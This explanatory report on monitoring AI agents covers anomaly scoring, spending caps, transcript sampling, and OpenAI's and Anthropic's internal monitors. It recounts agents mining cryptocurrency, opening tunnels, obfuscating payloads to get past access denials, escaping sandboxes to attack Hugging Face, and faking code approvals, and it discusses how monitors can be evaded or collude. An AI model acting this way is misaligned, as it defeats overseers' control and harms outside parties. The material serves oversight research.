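The median absolute deviation is the median of the runs' distances from their median value. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the values follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A run's score is its distance from the median divided by this scaled deviation. Suppose bug fixes use a median of 40,000 tokens, with a median absolute deviation of 8,000. A run of 120,000 tokens is 80,000 above the median, so it scores 80,000 / 11,861, or 6.7. A common rule is to flag scores above 3.5, so this run would raise an alert.

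The mean and standard deviation would be less reliable, because an extreme run distorts both. In a group of nine runs that use 26, 30, 32, 36, 40, 44, 48, 52 and 120 thousand tokens, the median is 40,000 and the median absolute deviation is 8,000. The 120,000-token run again scores 6.7, but it is only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. In a group of nine, no run can be more than 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, however many tokens it uses.

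One weakness of the score is that token use rarely follows a normal distribution. Most runs are fairly short and a few are very long. With a normal distribution, about 5 of 20,000 ordinary runs a day would score above 3.5. With a moderately skewed distribution that has the same median and deviation, about 176 would, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 29 hours.

Applying the formula to the logarithms of the token counts largely solves this problem. It brings false alerts back to about five a day, while the run of 120,000 tokens still scores 3.7. Logarithms also help detect suspiciously short runs. An agent that gives up immediately may use almost no tokens, but the original formula can never score it below −3.4, because the median is only 3.4 units above zero. On the logarithmic scale, a run of 5,000 tokens scores −6.9.

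Adjusting the formula doesn't help detect harm that uses a normal amount of resources. A run of 45,000 tokens scores 0.4 whether the extra tokens went into a longer explanation or into copying customer data to an outside server. In the Alex Turner run, the long wait might have raised an alert, but renaming the account used very few resources. A high score is therefore a reason to read a transcript, but a low one is almost no evidence that the run was safe.

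The comparison also fails if all the runs change together. If a software update makes every agent 50% more expensive, the median rises with them and no run stands out. A team can guard against this by also comparing today's median with last month's.

### Budgets and hard caps

A spending alert does nothing until somebody reads it, so an agent that gets stuck at midnight can keep spending until morning. Teams therefore set limits in advance. A budget is the amount a team expects to spend, and it usually triggers a warning when spending gets close to it, while a hard cap stops the run.

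For the bug fixes, a team might set a warning at 80,000 tokens and a cap at 150,000. The warning gives an operator time to investigate, and the cap limits the loss if nobody does. A lower cap saves more money but interrupts more legitimate work, so the software should stop an agent at a safe point when possible and save its work so that someone can resume it.

The cap has to be outside the agent's control, for example in the service that passes requests to the model. An agent that can edit its own settings might otherwise raise the cap to finish its task. The common setting for maximum output tokens can't replace the cap, because it limits only a single response and an agent can make any number of calls.

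A fleet's total token use can rise well above normal even if every run stays within its cap. If 20,000 runs a day use an average of 40,000 tokens each, the total is 800 million. With a cap of 150,000 per run, the total could reach 3 billion. An agent that starts ten others may also give each of them a fresh allowance. Because a trace records which agent started which, software can count all their tokens against one budget.

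Small changes across many runs are also hard to see one run at a time. Suppose 1,000 agents each spend an extra 4,000 tokens on something they should not be doing. Each run's score rises by only 0.3, well within the usual variation. But the average of 1,000 independent runs normally varies by only about 375 tokens, so a rise of 4,000 is easy to detect, at more than ten times the usual variation. Operators need to watch totals for each team, project and shared service as well as individual runs. Otherwise they may notice the combined load only when something breaks. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, a service outage was one of the signals.

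Even a total shows an operator only that something has changed. The cause may be a new customer, a price increase, a faulty update or agents working together, and somebody has to check the individual runs to find out which.

### ROME and the firewall alerts

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes an investigation that began with network traffic. The team was training ROME, a language model for agents, with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times with real tools and the training software strengthens the behaviour that leads to success. Each attempt ran in a sandbox with its own restrictions on network access.

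Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured network or an intruder.

The violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The researchers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs of those episodes contained the tool calls and code that had produced the traffic.

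The agent had used some of the servers' graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. In one case it had also set up a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from a server inside the network to an outside computer. Someone at the outside computer can use such a tunnel to enter the network, even if the firewall blocks all incoming connections. None of the tasks had asked for or required mining or a tunnel.

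The firewall was a good detector here because there is no legitimate reason to mine cryptocurrency on a training server. The mining probably wouldn't have stood out in token counts, since starting it takes only a few commands. Processor use might also have looked normal, because training keeps the processors busy. An agent that researches topics on the web would be harder to monitor with a firewall, as it may legitimately contact hundreds of unfamiliar sites in a day.

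But the firewall could not identify who or what had caused the traffic. An intruder could have triggered the same alerts, and this was one of the researchers' first guesses. To find the cause, they needed the problem to happen more than once and a second set of records with times that matched the alerts.

Repeated alerts make it easier to find the task that causes them. Suppose the training cycles through 10,000 tasks, and each is running 5% of the time. About 500 tasks are running at the first alert, and any of them could be responsible. If one task causes all the alerts, only about 25 other tasks will happen to be running at both the first and the second, and about one at all of the first three. A team could avoid this process of elimination by labelling every outgoing connection with the run that made it, so that the first alert would lead straight to a transcript.

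The logs establish that the agent issued the commands but do not fully explain why. The researchers call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training an agent to use tools. This could mean that the agent sought computing power or access because they were useful for its goals, or only that the actions were a by-product of the training. Outsiders cannot test either reading, because the published account includes neither the transcripts nor the number of episodes involved. Axios' headline, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), goes beyond this evidence by implying that the agent meant to escape and to hide what it was doing.

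The case also shows why a monitor should be independent of the system it watches. The team first learned of the problem from the cloud provider's firewall, not from its own training metrics. If the only monitor had been part of the training software, the researchers might have kept seeing an agent that was steadily improving at its tasks.

### Choosing which runs a person reads

People should read runs with unusual spending or network alerts, and divide their remaining reading time among runs that look normal. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that this division should depend on risk. An agent that checks loan applications should get far more scrutiny than one that summarises meetings. They write that companies currently decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets.

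They recommend the same approach for software monitors and for how much detail companies store, since keeping every step of every run is too expensive for many companies. Anthropic, for example, used to run a compute-intensive check for prohibited content on all of a model's output, which added about 23% to the computing needed. It now runs a light check on everything and the intensive one only on the small share that the light check flags, which adds about 1%.

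The table applies the idea to a team that can read 48 transcripts a day.

| What the agent can do | Runs a day | Transcripts read | Share read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change live systems or customer data | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Change code that a developer will review | 4,800 | 12 | 0.25% |
| Read and summarise documents | 15,000 | 12 | 0.08% |

If two of the day's four harmful runs are in the top tier, the team will find one about every four days, even if it picks transcripts from that tier at random. In the opening example, where the team samples at random from all runs, it finds one every 104 days.

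The tiers have to be based on what an agent can do, not on what its task is supposed to involve. A company that sorted runs by purpose would probably have put ROME's training episodes in the lowest tier, since they were practice tasks in a sandbox. For the same reason, someone should occasionally read transcripts from the lower tiers to check that those runs are harmless.

Reading more transcripts from some tiers than others also makes the raw results misleading. Suppose the readers find a fault in 3 of the 24 transcripts from the top tier, 1 of the 12 from the middle and none of the 12 from the bottom. The raw fault rate is 4 in 48, or 8%. Weighting each tier's rate by its number of runs gives an estimate of only about 2% for the whole fleet, and even that is rough because the sample is so small.

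Within a tier, a team may be able to use the agent's own uncertainty to choose what to review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *READY or Not*, using a method for working out how much human review an agent needs. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence as a percentage. Verdicts with confidence below a threshold went to a human reviewer, and the rest were accepted without review.

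The reliability of the agent and reviewers together depends on the share of verdicts that stand, $c$, how often those are right, $a$, and how often the reviewers are right about the rest, $h$:

$$\text{reliability} = c\,a + (1-c)\,h$$

Chatrath and colleagues used half of the questions to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to test it. A system passed if the combined reliability was at least 76% with 95% confidence. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, rather than having anyone review the verdicts.

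Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of verdicts sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of the verdicts that stood | about 78% | about 84% |
| Reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

The accuracy of the verdicts that stood can be calculated from the other published figures and the formula. Sonnet 5 needed about a quarter less review because its confidence better predicted its mistakes. In random pairs of one right and one wrong verdict, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. At a company with 20,000 such cases a day, Sonnet 5 would need 1,920 fewer reviews a day.

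Comparing the share of verdicts that need human review can exaggerate or hide a difference in how well two systems' stated confidence identifies their mistakes. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, yet Qwen needed review for 61.9% of its verdicts and MiniMax for 33.9%. Systems tend to state their confidence in a few round numbers, which allows only a few thresholds, and the nearest one for Qwen sent far more cases to people than the target required. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person.

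Assuming that reviewers are right 90% of the time may be too optimistic, because they would see the cases the agent found difficult, which people may also find difficult. Sonnet 5 would still have passed with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would have needed 81%. If reviewers approved every verdict, neither system would reach 76%.

Even good reviewers make confident mistakes. Of the 264 verdicts that Sonnet 5 kept above its threshold in the test, about 43 were wrong. Sending people more of the doubtful cases will not reveal these mistakes, so people also have to spend some of their reading time on verdicts in which the agent was confident.

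## AI laboratories monitoring their own coding agents

Another model can catch an agent's confident mistakes by reading its transcripts. OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their employees' coding agents this way. These agents can access some internal systems and read the code and documentation of the companies' safeguards, and in some cases they could try to change those safeguards.

OpenAI described its monitor in March 2026, and *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) summarises the design and first results. The monitor looks for misalignment, which here means behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with OpenAI's security and compliance rules.

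### From a finished session to a person

An employee gives an agent a task, and the agent works without waiting for the monitor. When the session ends, the monitor receives the whole record, including the instructions, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. In March the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most powerful models.

Unlike Claude Code's automated reviewer, OpenAI's monitor sees the agent's own explanations. These could mislead the monitor, but they are also evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

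The monitor assigns the behaviour a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the session ending. Serious cases go to OpenAI's Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team. People see only the sessions that the monitor flags, which also limits how many of their colleagues' conversations they read.

The 30 minutes start when the session ends, so if an agent deletes a database one minute into a two-hour session, the alert may arrive almost two and a half hours after the deletion, and somebody still has to open it. OpenAI wants to shorten the delay and eventually check actions before they happen. Its Auto-review tool, released the following month, checks requests to go outside the sandbox before the agent acts on them.

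In March, OpenAI said its monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from custom setups and agents running on employees' own machines. In July, an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems exposed a gap in coverage and led to changes. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, later estimated that the monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

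That leaves 6% to 25% outside monitoring, at least 60 times the share OpenAI gave in March. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the March figure covered only coding agents, while METR's covered all internal agents that used the stronger models. But anyone who applied the 99.9% figure to all of OpenAI's agents would have greatly underestimated how much went unmonitored.

### What the monitor found

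Most of the problems came from agents that were too eager to finish a task. In one case, an agent got the error "Access is denied" and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and assembled a payload in small steps so that no single step looked wrong. Eventually it switched to a method that respected the restriction. A reviewer that judged each command separately could easily have approved every step, but a monitor with access to the whole session can see what the steps do together.

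OpenAI traced this behaviour partly to the wording of its own developer prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every user's request), which had encouraged the agent to keep trying. Rewriting the prompt made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them. This is a good use of a slow monitor, because the alert led to a change that helped in later sessions even though it came too late to affect the original one.

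Other agents encoded their commands in base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, which hid the commands from simpler monitors. Some called other copies of themselves to get past a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet.

In one strange case, an automated script asked an agent for the time hundreds of times. The agent began replying with instructions apparently aimed at the sender, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI attributed this more to extreme confusion than to a serious attempt at manipulation. A reader of the post thought the agent was clearly trying to make the messages stop.

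OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for rare and serious forms of misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden plan. To apply this scale, the monitor has to judge the agent's motives as well as the damage, and two careful people who read the same transcript could not agree about the motives. A confused agent can also destroy as much data as a scheming one. A team that copies this approach would do better to grade harm and apparent intent separately, so that an accidental deletion of live data doesn't end up far down the queue.

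### Seven alerts a day

Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of coding runs. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, or roughly seven a day, and many of these were caused by OpenAI staff testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest alert level.

If "tens of millions" is read cautiously as 20 million, the agents made about 133,000 runs a day. Reading every transcript at ten minutes each would take about 22,000 hours a day, or about 2,800 full-time readers. At the same pace, one person could review seven alerts in about an hour, or in a working day if each took an hour to investigate.

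| | Per day |
|---|---|
| Runs, if the total was 20 million | 133,000 |
| Hours to read them all | 22,000 |
| Moderate alerts | about 7 |
| Hours to read those alerts | about 1 |

Even if all 1,000 alerts had been false, the false-positive rate would have been only 0.005%, or one run in 20,000. The better monitor in the opening example had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would have produced about 133 false alerts a day here.

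This ceiling applies only to alerts graded moderate or higher. "Moderate" implies a lower grade, but the published figures don't include how many runs received it. If the monitor gave 100,000 runs the lower grade, the queue would be short as much because of where OpenAI set the threshold as because of the monitor's accuracy. Someone would have to read a sample of those runs regularly to know whether that is a problem.

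### Why a short queue says little about recall

Reviewers would see seven alerts a day whether the monitor caught nearly every problem or very few. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 alerts were real problems. The monitor's recall was 91% if the runs contained 550 real problems, but only 10% if they contained 5,000.

OpenAI's main evidence on this point is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with others that nobody reported. Comparing the two sets of reports is a reasonable way to estimate what the monitor misses only if employees and the monitor detect problems independently, and they probably notice the same kinds of problem.

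Suppose the runs contain 1,000 obvious problems and 1,000 subtle ones, and the monitor catches all the obvious ones and 100 of the subtle ones. Its recall is 55%. If employees notice only the obvious problems, the monitor will have flagged every case they report, so its recall estimated from their reports will be 100%.

One commenter made much the same objection when OpenAI's post appeared, calling employee reports a low bar and asking how the monitor did against attacks designed to evade it. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitor replied that the model would first have to come up with such an attack. Current models plan in their written reasoning and seem unable to control what they write there, so the researcher expected the monitor to detect the planning. The researcher also called testing against deliberate evasion a high priority.

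OpenAI tested the monitor on an exercise in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, and the monitor got a perfect score. OpenAI acknowledges that the exercise is easier than real work in several respects, and that it can't yet confidently measure how many problems the monitor misses in everyday traffic. Some of the moderate alerts came from deliberate tests, which could help measure this, but only if OpenAI also counts the tests that raised no alert.

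The absence of any alert at the highest level is even harder to interpret. If ten runs had involved real scheming, and the monitor had a one-in-ten chance of recognising each, it would have missed all ten about 35% of the time. Nobody knows the true chance, because there are no confirmed real cases to test the monitor on and a scheming model would try to look ordinary. The lack of alerts is good evidence that blatant scheming is rare among these agents, but much weaker evidence that careful scheming is rare.

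### A model that watches its own kind

Another commenter asked why anyone should trust GPT-5.4 to report on agents that run on the same model or a closely related one. If the model began to scheme, it could simply not report itself.

The OpenAI researcher agreed that this was a concern and that the company needed to watch for collusion and measure it, but still thought using the most powerful models was better on balance. The researcher's reason was that the misbehaviour OpenAI actually sees is an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it. Several monitors read every run, including some built on older models.

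This reply is fairly convincing for the misbehaviour OpenAI has found. An agent that bends the rules to finish a bug fix has no obvious reason to protect another agent that does the same, and a monitor narrowly focused on its own task would presumably search hard for violations. But related models can also fail together without colluding. If both treat a certain workaround as normal engineering, the monitor will pass it.

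Additional monitors help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 20% of problems will together miss 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same problems. Using older models as monitors gives some protection against shared mistakes, but they come from the same company and were probably trained on much of the same data. A commenter pointed out that small models may be worse, because developers often train them to imitate the large ones, which could pass on the same flaws.

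Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates catastrophic harm as likely to be mitigated when the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts. It rates mitigation as only "somewhat likely" when the misalignment is unknown and pervasive, which is the case that worries the critics. Anthropic's monitors are also Claude models, so misalignment shared by all Claude models could affect the monitors as well as the agents.

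The researcher's argument about attacks also depends on agents continuing to reason in readable text, which training can undermine. A model penalised for writing that it plans to cheat may learn to cheat without writing about it. Developers therefore try to avoid grading the written reasoning, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally done so while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant but not GPT-5.5. It found no clear loss of readability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

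Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company found a similar mistake in a fraction of its own training runs and traced it to several misconfigurations. The company has since added technical safeguards against a repeat.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also proposed automated monitoring of models' written reasoning as a first defence against deceptive models. The framework is a policy for when to start monitoring, and it gives no figures on coverage or alerts to compare with those of the other two companies.

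Another objection was that OpenAI should not have published its monitoring coverage at all, because future models may learn from it how to avoid the monitor. The researcher thought that making monitoring normal across the industry was more important, and believed that other laboratories were doing worse. Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable its own monitoring, but describes them only in an unredacted version of its report, to keep them out of search engines and training data.

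### How much Anthropic reads

OpenAI's monitor reads nearly every run in the tools it covers, while the share Anthropic reads varies by type of traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists the rates. One Anthropic monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.6, reads only what the agent wrote. Another, built on Opus 4.8, also reads the prompt, which contains the request and the preceding conversation.

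| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

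A monitor that reads only the output can detect that an agent deleted files, but it may not be able to determine whether the user requested this. The second monitor can, and it covers more than the 25% of significant tool calls it checks. An agent's software sends the conversation back to the model with each new call, so a monitor that checks a later call also sees the actions before it. If an agent makes three more significant tool calls after a harmful one, and each has a 25% chance of selection, there is a 58% chance that the monitor will see the harmful action through at least one of them. This probably explains why about half of the text from common agent software passes through the second monitor at some point.

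A second stage filters out false positives and leaves about 50 runs a week for Anthropic's researchers to read. That is about seven a day, the same as OpenAI's figure, but the match may be a coincidence. A steady 50 a week could also reflect how many transcripts the researchers have time to read, in which case it would not measure how many problems there are.

At a monitoring rate of 0.2%, the monitor reads nothing from most runs. If the software selects individual calls at random, there is about an 18% chance that the monitor reads at least one call from an agent that makes 100. According to ai.rud.is, the 0.2% rate applied to all the cybersecurity incidents that prompted Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

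The main incident occurred in July, when the UK AI Security Institute tested models with internet access and without their usual safeguards. In 10 of 122 attempts at one challenge, the model took unauthorised action against real targets. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to fake approval for it.

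Agents inside Anthropic have also done damage while unmonitored. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many other jobs on the cluster. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check this against. New blocking controls would very likely have stopped the agent from skipping the permission checks, but monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

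On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. It also admitted that its earlier work had neglected evaluations. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A new classifier checks high-risk evaluations for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

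Anthropic had to modify this classifier before using it in training. If a model earns less reward whenever the classifier stops it, training may teach the model to avoid detection. That would weaken the classifier and possibly the monitors that later check the model's work.

Anthropic reports behaviour much like what OpenAI found. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes agents that worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and others that used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-fetching tool. Agents also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal.

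### When reviewers dismiss a correct flag

Anthropic has published one clear example of people overruling a monitor that was right. It used automated monitors to check the environments in which it trains models, each made up of a task, some tools and a way of scoring the result. The monitors looked for environments where a model could cheat or where the task was impossible to complete honestly, and people had to rule on each environment flagged.

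By spring 2026, teams were producing new training environments faster than the review system could vet them. In April, Anthropic froze changes for about a month and in that time flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for various faults. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

Nobody has shown that the workload caused those dismissals. Reviewers may have lacked time, or the criteria, which Anthropic is now tightening, may have been too loose. A team that measures only how often its monitor flags something will miss flags that reviewers wrongly dismiss. It could check for these by giving a sample of dismissed flags to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first verdict.

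A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. For eleven months, until April 2026, a setting switched off Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous biological content in conversations between its models and the outside contractors who rate their answers. The same setting switched off the log of what the classifiers flagged, so the missing entries looked the same as a period with nothing to flag. About 50,000 people took part in roughly 133 million exchanges in that time. A later search of the surviving transcripts found no worrying misuse.

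### METR's judgement

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low as of July. It attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

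They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, Anthropic has not yet had to rely on the monitoring for its intended purpose, and will depend on it more with each more capable model.

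METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic checked it. The veto is less troubling because the verdict was not favourable. METR also stress-tested the monitoring at both companies and found vulnerabilities, and the companies say they have fixed at least some of them.

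Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes a public measure of how well people can oversee the company's agents and intervene in what they do. The measure would be most useful to outsiders if it gave the share of runs monitored and the share of planted test runs caught, separately for coding, evaluations and training, because a single average could be high even if the runs most likely to cause harm went unmonitored.

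## OpenAI's July 2026 incident: alerts that did not stop the agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's coding-agent monitor did not read these runs, but staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the attack. Each time, the agents kept running or soon started again.

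OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 gives the fullest account of the alerts and decisions, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises that report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, covers what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July but not OpenAI's safeguards or response. Almost all the public evidence about the company's decisions therefore comes from the company itself.

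### A test that some agents could not pass

The evaluation, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that stop its public models from doing such work and relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no internet access and no contact with the others, but all could install software from a shared package server.

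The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The agents rarely gave up on them, and some agents had budgets large enough to keep going for days. The agents looked for ways to cheat and found that they could use the package server to reach the internet and leave messages for one another.

METR estimates that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, and most of the agents already had the correct answer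 through a shortcut, so the attack gained them nothing.

### Three warnings before the attack

On 12 May, an agent in a training run posted the first message on the package server, asking whether anyone had a missing file. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the server. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access it should not have had. OpenAI has not named the team or explained what it did with this information.

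The delay mattered because OpenAI was still training its models. The company began training the persistent model on 11 June, about two weeks after the sighting, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at a security conference. The model had access to the same server and the messages on it. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during one of the model's training runs. The company thinks that training reinforced the behaviour and probably made a message board a more obvious idea during the July evaluations.

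On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which something on the research network was checking many machines for open connections. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but a likely one is that people expect a hacking test to produce hacking, so the alert looked benign. The responders already had the right explanation, so a better detector would not have helped. They apparently lacked a rule that an agent must stop when it leaves its sandbox, even if its task is to hack.

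*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. The technical report documents such a decision only for 27 June. Letting an evaluation run then was arguably worse, because the responders knew much more by that point about what the agents were doing.

The third warning was an outage late on 4 July, when the agents used the package server so heavily that it failed. After a monitoring alert the next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents had taken control of the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July, according to the technical report, although OpenAI's summary lists the rebuild under 8 July.

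Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

The responders had treated the problem as a security flaw and repaired it. But the agents still had impossible tasks and the same reasons to cheat, so they found other flaws. The old message board would have been a strong clue that the problem was the agents' behaviour as well as the software. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response were not aware of the board or of how much the communication mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and the June responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI's reports don't show that anyone passed on what they knew about it, whereas at Target the monitoring team in Bangalore had at least escalated its alert.

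### An attack that another company noticed

Early on Saturday 11 July, agents used stolen credentials and a flaw in Hugging Face's software to extract confidential data from its servers. By the afternoon they were running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

OpenAI's timeline lists no alert at OpenAI between 5 and 19 July. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. It has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend response was slower than it wanted.

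Alerts came on weekends at OpenAI too: the port-sweep alert on a Saturday, and the alerts of 5 and 19 July on Sundays. The timing may be a coincidence, and neither OpenAI nor METR discusses whether a smaller weekend staff affected the decisions.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. It described a swarm of AI agents in short-lived sandboxes, apparently running on software for security research. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had recently found that its hacking agents had taken over an internal server, and it had restarted the agents' evaluations four days before the attack. Other organisations also run such agents, so the connection is much easier to see in hindsight. Still, a responder who knew about both the disclosure and the agents' earlier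 internet access would have had good reason to check for a link.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the agents came on 19 July, when its security tool detected unusual activity by accounts associated with the package server. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The security tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors |
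| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine underneath the package server |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:00 | An agent takes over connections that other agents use in the evaluation |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation |

The alert came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later. OpenAI does not report when someone first opened the alert, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was waiting and how much was investigation. The agents gained much of their access to the research systems during those hours. OpenAI does not report any attempt to use the sensor credentials, but an agent that could switch off the sensors could have prevented later alerts.

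On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

Stopping the agents completely took longer. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but OpenAI then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. It is now building a tool that can stop every run of a given kind at once.

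### Why the warnings had so little effect

OpenAI attributes the incident partly to gaps in monitoring. Before July, it monitored models' written reasoning mainly in internal coding agents and also in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. Some agents wrote that they were attacking an outside company and probably exceeding their task, but no monitor read it. OpenAI had to rely on network and system alerts, which can show what an agent did but not why.

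OpenAI also acknowledges weaknesses in how it escalated early signs. In its technical report, it promises to "clarify decision rights" and to specify which teams must respond, though it does not directly state that staff were unsure who could stop an evaluation. It adds that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incident, which could explain some of the inaction. A security team may see an attack from a hacking evaluation as a normal part of the test, while a research team may see it as the kind of cheating that is common in training.

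*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) says that OpenAI missed warning signs and failed to act on them. More monitoring can solve only the first problem, and on 27 June people had already received the alert, investigated it and found the cause.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* investigation from 29 September. According to the investigation, two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no additional security measures followed.

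The *Times* had seen messages about this, but the claim that nothing changed comes from the anonymous employees. Their warning, as quoted, was general and did not mention a message board. If the account is accurate, better communication would not have been enough, because the executives had heard about the problem and decided that speed mattered more.

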